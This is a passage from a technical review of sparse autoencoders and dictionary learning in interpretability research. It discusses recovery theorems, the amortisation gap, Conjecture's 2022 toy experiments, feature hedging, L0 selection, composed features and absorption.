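A square dictionary contains no superposition, so neither result covers the case that matters most for neural networks. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, allow N to be much larger than D. Their first main theorem makes these assumptions:

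- No two planted features have a cosine above $\mu/\sqrt{D}$.
- All features fire about equally often, and any three fire together at most a constant factor more often than they would if they were independent.
- The nonzero coefficients average zero, have absolute values between 1 and a constant, and are independent of each other once it is settled which features fire.
- The number firing per sample satisfies

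$$k \le c\,\min\!\left(N^{2/5},\ \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\mu \log D}\right)$$

Given enough samples, a polynomial-time algorithm then recovers every planted feature to any desired accuracy, up to order and sign. It also tolerates considerable random noise.

The algorithm starts by comparing pairs of samples. If two samples share no feature, their inner product consists only of small overlaps between different features and stays below 1/2 in absolute value with high probability. A larger inner product indicates a shared feature. The algorithm links such pairs, looks for large clusters of linked samples, and takes each cluster to be the samples on which one feature fires. Within a cluster, the data vary most along that feature's direction, so the direction is easy to estimate. Arora and colleagues note that this last step resembles K-SVD's update and may help explain why K-SVD works.

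The bound on k is restrictive at realistic sizes. With 12,288 random features in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two is about 0.2, so μ is between 5 and 6. If the unspecified constant c is 1, the bound allows only about 0.7 features per sample. The theorem describes what happens as the dimensions grow without limit, so its bound at D = 768 doesn't mean much. But the theorem doesn't support recovery at the sizes where people train SAEs.

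A second theorem by Arora and colleagues allows more dependence between features and drops the requirement that coefficients average zero. This brings it closer to SAE data, where coefficients are positive. However, it limits k to roughly $D^{1/4}$, which is about 5 in 768 dimensions, and overlap between features lowers that limit further.

K-SVD has no comparable guarantee and can get stuck in local minima. Aharon and colleagues warned of this and recommended replacing rarely used atoms and near-duplicates with signals that the dictionary represented badly. Spielman and colleagues tested K-SVD on square dictionaries with 10 to 60 atoms and kept the best of five random starts, but it could still end in a local optimum on fairly sparse problems. Small changes in procedure can also have large effects. In *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026), MOD failed completely when each sparse-coding step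 ran to convergence, but it recovered many atoms almost perfectly when sparse coding stopped after a single step. A version that combined five random starts, using clustering to identify the atoms that recurred, recovered all 500. A low score on planted data may therefore reflect the optimiser more than the data or the objective.

### Sparse autoencoders and the amortisation gap

An SAE differs from all these algorithms in how it computes codes. K-SVD solves a small optimisation problem for every signal, whereas an SAE learns one encoder and applies it to every activation, which is much faster. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all later uses. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. The amortisation gap is the loss from using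 the encoder's code instead of the best sparse code for an activation.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap can't be zero for a standard SAE. They consider sparse features projected into fewer dimensions than there are features, under conditions where compressed sensing theory guarantees that the correct code is recoverable. Even then, an encoder made of one linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity can't return the correct code for every activation. More training doesn't help, because the limit comes from the form of the encoder.

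The four atoms above show why. Suppose the coefficients can be any positive numbers and at most two atoms fire at once. The latent for $a_4 = (1, 1, 1)$ should fire exactly when $a_4$ is present. It computes a weighted sum of the three coordinates plus a bias, and it fires when the result is positive. Its weight on the first coordinate cannot be positive, or it would fire whenever $a_1$ was strong enough. The same applies to $a_2$ and $a_3$ and the other two coordinates. Its bias cannot be positive either, or it would fire when no atom did. The result for (1, 1, 1) is therefore a sum of numbers that are zero or negative, so the latent never fires on its own feature. A search for the shortest code avoids this problem, because (1, 1, 1) needs one atom if the code uses $a_4$ and three if it doesn't.

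O'Neill and colleagues then separated encoding from decoding in synthetic experiments by comparing methods when the true codes were known, when the true dictionary was known, and when neither was known. More elaborate inference methods were substantially better than the SAE encoder at finding the correct codes, with little extra computation.

An SAE can have an amortisation gap and still recover directions very well, as the ReLU SAE of Choi and colleagues did. The theorem concerns codes and does not establish how much a poor encoder distorts the decoder during training. A stronger encoder does not guarantee a better dictionary either, as we will see from the overfitting of matching-pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench.

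There is at least one positive theorem for SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, the 2025 paper that uses the Feature Recovery Rate, proves that a training algorithm called bias adaptation recovers all the planted features when the data follow the paper's statistical model, in which activations are sparse mixtures of the features. The algorithm adjusts the latents' biases during training so that the latents fire at a suitable rate. The guarantee depends on both the data model and the algorithm, so it doesn't apply to an L1 or TopK SAE with ordinary training.

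### Which conditions anyone can check

The number of samples is the easiest condition to meet for a real network. Researchers can generate billions of activations, and even $D^2 \log^2 D$ is only about 26 million when $D = 768$. They also know $D$ exactly.

Almost everything else in the theorems concerns the true features: how many there are, how much they overlap, how many fire at once, how often they fire together, and how much their magnitudes vary. The same properties can be measured for the latents of a trained SAE, but those measurements describe the learned dictionary. If the SAE has mixed or split the true features, its latents will have different overlaps and firing rates, so it would be circular to justify the SAE by low overlap or rare co-firing among its latents.

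Some of the assumptions are probably false for language models. A square dictionary rules out superposition, equal firing rates don't fit the long tail of rare latents in trained SAEs, and mean-zero coefficients conflict with features whose coefficients are never negative. These are sufficient conditions, so recovery is no longer guaranteed when they are violated, but it may still succeed.

The encoder is easier to test because the test does not require knowing the true features. If a search with the decoder held fixed finds a code for an activation that is both sparser and more accurate than the encoder's, the encoder has an amortisation gap on that activation.

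Repeated training also partly tests uniqueness. If the data determined a single sparse dictionary and training always reached it, two SAEs with different random starts would learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same language-model data learn different ones, so at least one of those conditions fails, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, since two runs can reach the same wrong minimum.

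## The 2022 toy dataset that brought the test to interpretability

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture brought the planted-feature test from signal processing to interpretability in an interim report of December 2022. Elhage and colleagues had described superposition three months earlier, and Conjecture wanted a way to undo it with little compute. The Conjecture team chose a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty because it is simple and scales well. They weren't sure it would work, since an SAE might find a dictionary that rebuilt the data accurately but bore little relation to the planted features.

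### The data

They drew 512 planted features uniformly from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. Each sample has five active features on average, each with a magnitude drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. *Explaining taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2023), a plain-language account of the report, puts the dataset at about 15 million samples. With an average of five active features, roughly 3% of samples, or about half a million, contain exactly one feature and so lie exactly on a planted direction. That is about 1,000 samples per feature if all features are equally common.

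Interference is also mild. The five features that fire typically produce cross-talk of about $\sqrt{5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} / 256} \approx 0.08$ in a silent feature, where 1/3 is the mean squared magnitude. Features that fire have an average magnitude of 0.5, about six times as large. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, where a BatchTopK SAE recovered almost none of the features, the cross-talk is about 0.45 and the magnitudes are around 1.

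The authors also wanted some features to be more common than others and some to fire together. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reimplemented the procedure and printed their code, which works as follows:

1. Fill a 512 × 512 matrix $A$ with standard normal draws, once for the whole dataset, and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma = AA^{\mathsf T}$.
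2. For each sample, draw 512 correlated normal values $z_i$ with covariance $\Sigma$.
3. Convert each $z_i$ to a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z_i$.
4. Raise $u_i$ to the power $0.99\,i$, where $i$ runs from 0 to 511, so that features late in the list get lower values.
5. Rescale the values to add up to 5, cap them at 1, and use them as the firing probabilities for independent coin tosses.

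The code makes feature frequencies much less unequal than the description suggests. Each $z_i$ has a variance of about 512, so its standard deviation is about 23, but step 3 treats it as 1. Nearly nine in ten values of $z_i$ therefore fall beyond ±3, where $u_i$ is almost exactly 0 or 1 and raising it to a power barely changes it. The first feature fires about twice as often as the second because its exponent is zero, but the last fires only about 11% less often than the second. If the frequency fell by 1% from each feature to the next, the last would fire about 1/170 as often as the first.

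The correlations are small too. Two of the $z_i$ typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04, positive or negative, so knowing that one feature fired changes the probability of another by only about 3%. A reader of the interim report asked whether the features were correlated at all, since the coin tosses are independent once the probabilities are set. The authors agreed that the tosses are independent in that sense. The features are still slightly correlated because their probabilities change together from sample to sample.

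The original code was proprietary, so it may have differed from this version. But the authors later listed too little variation in firing probability as a possible flaw in their data. If the two versions match, the 2022 results apply to features that are nearly independent and nearly equally common.

### What the SAE recovered

The SAE had 512 latents, the same as the number of planted features, except in experiments that varied its size. With $D$ for the number of dimensions and $m$ for the number of latents, the loss was

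$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

To score recovery, the authors introduced MMCS to this field. Tristan Hume, who was working on the same problem at Anthropic, commented that his team had a similar score based on the length of the difference between the planted and learned vectors. For unit vectors, this length and the cosine can each be computed from the other, because the squared length is 2 minus twice the cosine. Hume liked MMCS for its readable scale from 0 to 1. His team had so far used only synthetic features that were independent and equally common.

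MMCS was close to 1 for penalties $\alpha$ from about 0.03 to about 0.3, whereas 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19 by chance. The SAE had found the planted features even though no term in its loss referred to them.

With a weaker penalty, the SAE still reconstructed the data accurately but recovered the features poorly. In an extreme case, an SAE with 512 latents can give each of the 256 coordinates one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values. It then reconstructs every vector perfectly, whether or not the data has any sparse structure, and its MMCS is again about 0.19. Its loss comes entirely from the penalty. On an average sample its latent values add up to about 16, compared with 2.5 for the planted magnitudes. But the planted solution has some reconstruction error, because a ReLU encoder can't remove all the cross-talk, so when $\alpha$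 is small enough the useless dictionary has the lower loss.

Too strong a penalty causes the opposite problem. Multiplying the loss by $D$ gives the form used earlier in this report, with $\lambda = \alpha D / m$. Suppose one feature fires alone with magnitude $c$, and its latent points in exactly the right direction. The loss is then $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$. At $\alpha = 0.3$ and 512 latents, $\lambda/2$ is 0.075, so the optimal $f$ is 0.075 too low, and it is zero for the weakest 7.5% of firings. By $\alpha = 4$, $\lambda/2$ reaches 1, and the optimal $f$ is zero for every feature that fires alone.

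Dictionary size mattered less, provided it was large enough. Recovery was good from 512 latents up to about eight times that number. Spare latents do not lower MMCS, so this result shows only that the larger dictionaries contained the correct directions.

Others soon obtained the same results. Logan Riggs and a co-author reproduced the main plots in *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* and published their code. Heap and colleagues also found near-perfect recovery over a middle range of penalties, using only 10,000 samples and holding out 10% of them for evaluation. Each feature fired fewer than 100 times in the remaining samples, so recovering the features in this dataset doesn't seem to require much data.

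### Three signals for unknown features

Computing MMCS requires knowing the true features, which are unknown in a real network. The 2022 study therefore looked for signs of a good penalty and dictionary size that don't depend on the true features, and checked on the toy data whether those signs appeared where MMCS was high.

The first was dead latents, which never fire. When there are fewer latents than planted features, every latent can reduce the reconstruction error by representing something the others miss. Once every feature has a latent, an extra one can only duplicate what another already represents. The L1 penalty doesn't rule out exact duplicates, because splitting an activation of 1 between two identical latents incurs the same penalty as giving it all to one. But training rarely produces exact duplicates. If one copy points in a slightly wrong direction, using it adds error, and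 training tends to shift activation to the more accurate copy until the other stops firing. Dead latents therefore suggest that the dictionary has more latents than there are features.

The second signal, which the authors called loss stickiness, was a range of penalties over which the loss barely changed. If an SAE has found the planted features, changing its dictionary when the penalty rises slightly would barely reduce the loss, because no other dictionary gives a much sparser code. An SAE with too few latents has no such stable solution, so its reconstruction keeps getting less accurate and its code sparser as the penalty rises. To show this in one plot, the authors took the logarithms of the reconstruction and L1 losses, standardised them and added them together, but the result was hard to read. They later dropped the signal, explaining that they had no theoretical objection to it but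 had combined the losses poorly.

The third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The authors computed the larger dictionary's MMCS with the smaller one in place of the planted features. If both are large enough, both should contain the planted features and agree closely. The authors expected that if the smaller one was too small, it would learn mixtures of features, which the larger one would not contain. If both are too large, the smaller one's dead latents should have no good match and lower the average. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and the authors reported that it did.

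*Explaining taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* disputes that reading of the plot. Agreement appears to be highest at 256 latents, half the true number, with a penalty of about 0.18. The suggested explanation is that a small dictionary learns the most common planted features individually instead of mixing them. A larger dictionary contains those features too, so the two agree. If this is right, high agreement is evidence that the smaller dictionary's latents are real features, but not that it has found all of them. Agreement also fails to detect any mixture of features that both dictionaries learn.

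### The small transformer

The authors then trained SAEs on a language model of their own, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. A transformer passes a vector, here 256 numbers long, from layer to layer, and each layer contains a small network called an MLP that processes it. They trained the SAEs on the 1,024 numbers inside the second layer's MLP.

All three plots differed from those for the toy data. No latents died, even in the largest dictionaries. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, but there was no clear optimum. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features.

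Taken at face value, the lack of dead latents meant that the layer had more features than the largest dictionary had latents. The 2022 report called this very weak evidence for over 100,000 features, or about 100 for each of the 1,024 dimensions. But this inference assumes that spare latents die, as they did on the toy data. In an SAE that hasn't finished training, they may not have died yet, and in noisy data they may stay alive by fitting the noise.

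The authors' list of possible reasons for the mismatch included both kinds of problem. The SAEs may have been too small or may not have converged. The toy data may also have been wrong in several ways:

- It had no background noise.
- It gave each feature one exact direction, whereas a real feature might be spread over a range of directions.
- Its random directions had many negative coordinates, whereas the numbers inside an MLP are usually positive.
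- It had only twice as many features as dimensions.
- Its firing frequencies and correlations may have been unrealistic.

### Objections from readers

Readers added to this list in the comments. One asked why every feature had the same scale, with unit directions and magnitudes between 0 and 1, when features in a real network need not be equally strong. The researchers conceded that they had no principled reason and suggested making some features systematically weaker than others.

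The same reader asked why the researchers had put the features into superposition by hand instead of training a small network to compress a list of known features, as Elhage and colleagues did, and running the SAE on its activations. The researchers replied that such a network spreads its features about as far apart as it can, and that random directions in 256 dimensions achieve nearly the same thing without any training. This is true of the typical angle between features, but a trained network may also place particular features closer together or further apart depending on how they are used, which random directions can't reproduce. The researchers later said that the feedback had made them less confident in their method. They were more enthusiastic about the reader's other suggestion, to train a network that computes with known features in superposition, which they saw as a possible step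 between toy data and language models.

Another reader proposed testing for false positives by training an SAE on data that clearly doesn't contain many features, such as a dozen Gaussian clusters. The interim report had no such test. Heap and colleagues later included a related control, Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation as the planted data. SAEs needed much denser codes on the Gaussian data to explain the same share of the variance. An SAE's tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity is therefore some evidence of whether the data has sparse structure, at least when the planted structure is this clean.

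### The follow-up and Sharkey's retrospective

In April 2023, Sharkey published *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, in which the plots for the toy data and a language model looked much more alike. Sharkey attributed the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained SAEs. This is plausible for the largest dictionaries, because an SAE with 100,000 latents on 1,024 dimensions has about 200 million weights, and the earlier SAEs were trained on about 15 million activations.

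The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undertraining, because the toy data and the language model also changed. In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, the toy data now had eight times as many features as dimensions, and the feature frequencies followed a power law. The language model was far smaller, with 16 numbers passing between layers and 64 inside each MLP. The better match could have come from longer training, more realistic toy data or a simpler network.

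The update very tentatively estimated that one layer of this model has between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But of the 31 latents that the slides list as a random sample, six are marked as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things. One of these six fired both on abbreviations for "equations" and on words about the brain.

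*Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* obtained similar results on a model that passes 32 numbers between layers. The number of latents with close matches in larger dictionaries was much higher than the number of activation dimensions. This shows that the SAEs learned those directions repeatedly, but concluding that the directions are correct features relies on the toy data.

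In a later retrospective in the comments of the interim report, Sharkey again suspected that the SAEs trained on the first language model had been undertrained. He regretted giving a specific number of features, 100,000, and thought many people had read too much into it despite the warnings around it. He suggested that it would have been better to leave out the number, or the language-model results altogether.

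He also called it a mistake to divide the L1 penalty by the number of latents. Since $\lambda = \alpha D / m$, an SAE with eight times as many latents had an effective penalty one eighth as strong at the same $\alpha$. This made good settings harder to find. It also helps explain why the value of $\alpha$ at which the penalty became too strong rose steadily with dictionary size, a pattern that had puzzled a reader.

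Sharkey was reasonably happy with the report overall. He estimated that it had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months, and pointed to two groups, one of them at Anthropic, that used SAEs or a slight modification of them in 2023. Hume's comment shows that the Anthropic group had already been working on the method, so the report's influence there is unclear. Sharkey's remaining concern was that SAEs probably find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which needn't be the ones the network uses in its computation. The toy data couldn't test this, because no network had computed anything with the planted features.

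## Correlated features

Features fired almost independently in the toy data of Sharkey and colleagues, but features in real text are often correlated. For example, the word "Paris" makes a mention of France more likely, and a passage of French poetry makes computer code less likely. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted two features and varied how often they fired together. When the SAE had too few latents, it mixed the two features, even though they were perpendicular and the data had no noise. The paper calls this hedging. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists the paper as a preprint without peer review, but the main effect is simple enough to derive by hand.

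### Two features and one latent

The planted features are perpendicular unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ in 50 dimensions. Each fires with magnitude 1, and feature 1 fires on 25% of samples. The SAE has a single latent, so ideally it would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Let $q_1$ be the probability that feature 2 fires when feature 1 does, and $q_0$ the probability that feature 2 fires when feature 1 does not.

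Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 does, always with a value of 1. The reconstruction then takes only two values: the decoder bias $b$ when the latent is silent, and $b + w$ when it fires, where $w$ is the decoder direction. Squared error is lowest when each of these equals the average activation of the samples it stands for:

$$b = q_0\, d_2, \qquad b + w = d_1 + q_1\, d_2$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

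$$w = d_1 + (q_1 - q_0)\, d_2$$

The latent therefore includes a component of feature 2 whenever feature 1 changes the odds of feature 2. This component is negative if the two features tend not to occur together.

The table applies the formula to the four cases that Chanin and colleagues trained and, in the last row, to a stronger correlation that they did not test.

| Relation between the features | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Share of $d_2$ in $w$ | Cosine to $d_1$ | MMCS over both features |
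|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.55 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.995 | 0.45 |
| Feature 2 fires only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Strongly correlated | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The cosine to $d_1$, which is also the MCC when there is only one latent, again barely changes with mild mixing. MMCS is worse because positive mixing raises it. A latent that represents feature 1 perfectly scores 0.50, and the badly mixed latent in the last row scores 0.70 because it also points partway towards feature 2.

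The trained SAEs mostly behaved as the formula predicts. With independent features, the latent learned $d_1$ alone and the decoder bias learned $d_2$ with a magnitude of 0.2. With negatively correlated features, the latent contained a negative component of $d_2$. When feature 2 fired only with feature 1, the share of $d_2$ was about 0.25, slightly more than the predicted 0.2, because a real latent's value can vary and so it can fire more strongly when both features are present. The best direction is then the one along which the data varies most (its first principal component), which gives a share of 0.25 for these probabilities.

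### When a penalty helps

For positively correlated features, Chanin and colleagues saw hedging at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. An encoder that mixes in some of $d_2$ also fires on samples where feature 2 appears alone, and a strong penalty discourages those extra firings. With almost no penalty, the best share of $d_2$ is about 0.23. It falls to 0.1 if the latent fires only with feature 1. The formula still leaves a small component of feature 2, slightly more than the paper reports at an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

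A stronger penalty did not help in the other two cases. If feature 2 never fires alone, mixing it in causes no extra firings, and a negative component causes none either.

Chanin and colleagues also directly calculated the loss of a single latent as they turned it from $d_1$ towards $d_2$. In one example, feature 1 fires alone on 30% of samples and both features fire on 10%. A latent pointing exactly along $d_1$ has an expected squared error of 0.10, and the best mixture has 0.07. If the two percentages are swapped, the errors are 0.30 and 0.05. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 hardly moves either minimum. The mixture has a lower loss than the true feature direction, so better optimisation would make the problem worse.

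The control was an SAE with two latents, one for each feature. It recovered both directions perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with the coefficient of 0.001 that had produced hedging before. Correlation of these strengths did not by itself prevent recovery. However, when one feature fires only with the other, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, which the next section covers.

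### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be usual in language models, because SAEs are probably too narrow and most features are probably correlated with others. The true features of a language model aren't known, so they tested for hedging indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that the SAE has no room for, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing latent.

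They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, for 250 million tokens (word fragments). They then added 64 latents to a copy of each SAE and trained both versions for another 250 million tokens. To calculate the hedging degree, they took the difference between the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how much of it lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the same quantity for 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption should alter only the encoder of an existing latent.

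Hedging degree was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it stayed above zero at 65,536 latents. It was higher in BatchTopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs, which fits the toy-model result that an L1 penalty can suppress positive mixing. A very low L0 also seemed to raise hedging degree in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small width did.

This is weaker evidence than the toy experiment. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any random drift in the old ones are likely to lie towards the high-variance directions. Averaging may also explain some of the trend with width. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent SAE by half but a 65,536-latent SAE by only 0.1%, so the average old latent would change less in the wide SAE even if each new latent disturbed the same number of old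 ones.

In a case study, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The original latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in linking style sheets and other files. Hedging predicts a loss in this kind of latent, although one example can't show how common it is.

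### An L0 below the true one

An SAE with enough latents can still fail to recover the planted features if too few latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fired on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

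They then set the L0, averaged over a batch, to 1.8. This SAE started from the correct dictionary, so any departure from it had to come from the training loss. The latents for the four features all acquired a positive component of the shared feature. With a correlation of −0.4, the component was negative, and with no correlation, the latents did not mix features. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the planted features.

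When a sample has more features than the SAE may use latents, some feature that is present goes unrepresented. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but its own latent misses the cut. Now tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, from $d_i$ to $d_i + \varepsilon\, d_j$, rescaled to length 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that for an SAE with a shared encoder and decoder and no biases, the expected squared error initially changes at the rate

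$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\; \mathbb{E}[\,c_i c_j \mid A\,]$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the magnitudes of the two features. On samples outside $A$, the tilt does harm only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum.

The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. Magnitudes are positive, so the slope is always negative, which predicts positive mixing for any two features that ever compete for a place. But the trained SAEs didn't mix independent features, and they mixed negatively correlated ones with a negative sign. The paper attributes the sign to the expectation in the formula, but that expectation can't be negative. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, is a more likely explanation. As in the single-latent case, the bias already supplies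 the average amount of the missing feature, so tilting a latent helps only if the feature is missing more or less often than usual when that latent fires.

### Fifty features

The larger experiment has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. Firing probabilities fall steadily from 0.345 for the first feature to 0.05 for the last. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, but these probabilities add up to about 9.9, so one of the printed figures seems slightly off.

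With 50 latents and an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

To check that the loss was responsible, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE directly from the planted directions and restricted it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents were all wrong. The trained SAE also had the lower error at every other L0 below the true one. This undermines the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve, because the correct dictionary would have the higher curve at these L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw a milder version of this problem on the much larger synthetic data of SynthSAEBench,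 where stronger correlations raised explained variance but slightly lowered the accuracy of latents as detectors.

If the L0 changes during training, starting above the right value is safer than starting below it. When the L0 fell from 20 to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

The best L0 depends on the SAE's width. An SAE with only 25 latents did best at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features fire on an average sample. Its latents still mixed in some of the other 25 features, as expected from hedging.

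### Finding the right L0 without the features

In these experiments, latents became more similar to one another as they became more mixed. Suppose two latents contain the same third feature, in amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is then $\gamma_i \gamma_j$ instead of zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions, a measure they call $c_{\text{dec}}$, and choosing the L0 at which it is lowest. Computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't require the true features.

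On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The minimum was still roughly at the true L0 when the 50 features were represented in 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap. This is only mild superposition, with 1.25 features per dimension.

For language models, the authors compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents classify labelled properties of a text. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and on Llama-3.2-1b, a small model from Meta. Probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise sharply. Most of the publicly available SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

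In one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. There may not be a single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

The measure also relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If a network places related features close together, a correct dictionary could have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than an incorrect one. The measure can't detect some mixtures either. The two even mixtures that scored 0.71 on MCC earlier, $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(d_1 - d_2)/\sqrt{2}$, are perpendicular, so they add nothing to $c_{\text{dec}}$.

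### Composed features

An earlier toy experiment produced this kind of mixture. In 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that an L1 penalty encourages latents for common combinations of features. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular and both fire with magnitude 1. Two separate latents have activations that sum to 2, while a single "red triangle" latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which makes the penalty 29% lower.

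*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two pairs of features. Every sample contained one feature from each pair, such as a colour and a shape. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the members of each pair in opposite directions and the two pairs at right angles. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the four diagonals, each combining one feature from each pair, whatever the learning rate or penalty. Penalising similarity between latents didn't help, because the diagonals are exactly as far apart as the planted directions.

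Readers disputed that this was a failure. In the first version of the data, both features on a sample had the same magnitude, so every activation lay on a diagonal. One latent per sample was enough, and anyone looking at a scatter plot would also have chosen the diagonals. Anders conceded that the planted features were not the real features of that dataset.

In a second version, the two magnitudes were independent, so the points filled a square. Reconstructing a typical point then takes two latents with either the planted directions or the diagonals, so the two dictionaries are equally sparse by L0. But if the magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, the latent values add up to 1 on average for the planted directions and 0.94 for the diagonals, so the L1 penalty favours the diagonals.

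In the third version, the most troubling for SAEs, 75% of samples contained only one feature. The average total is now 0.63 for the planted directions and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the loss favours the planted ones. SAEs found them more often than before, but not reliably. The problem here seems to be that training stopped at a worse solution than the best available. Till suggested in the comments that an SAE this small might get stuck more easily than a large one.

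A later study also found SAEs far from the solutions that theory describes. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on planted features that systematically co-occur, expecting each SAE to either recover the features or merge them, but none did. Although reconstruction was nearly perfect, the median best cosine was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many latents fired as there were active features. Sharkey and colleagues also saw accurate reconstruction with poor recovery when their penalty was too weak. Plascencia's runs cover only ten of 165 planned settings, so other settings may give different results. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a trained SAE has the mixture that minimises its loss.

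### Error or fair summary

If two features always fired together in the same proportion, the activations would contain only their sum. No method could separate them, and a low recovery score would reflect only the experimenter's choice to describe the data as having two features instead of one.

Even strongly correlated features are usually far from this extreme. With the probabilities in the last row of the table, both features fire on 22.5% of samples and exactly one fires on 10%. A million samples would include about 100,000 on which only one feature fires, which is plenty of evidence that there are two. An SAE with one latent still has to leave something out, and the mixture is the summary that lets it reconstruct activations most accurately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) takes a similar view of dictionaries in general and studies what the best ones look like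 without assuming that sparse features generated the data.

The mixture is harder to defend for interpretability, because the share of feature 2 in the latent, $q_1 - q_0$, depends on how often the features occur together in the training text. An SAE trained on the same network with different text could therefore learn a different direction. Mixing also matters for steering a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", and that the reverse of a feature's direction need not represent anything in the model. They suspect that this partly explains why steering with SAE latents has often been disappointing.

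## Features arranged in a hierarchy

Some features fire only when a more general feature does, as "golden retriever" does with "dog". Researchers call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. An SAE with only one latent for the pair hedges. If it has a latent for each, it tends to fail in a different way, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The parent's latent stops firing whenever the child is present, and the child's latent supplies the parent's direction as well as its own.

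### The toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One fired on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each, always with magnitude 1. They trained an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

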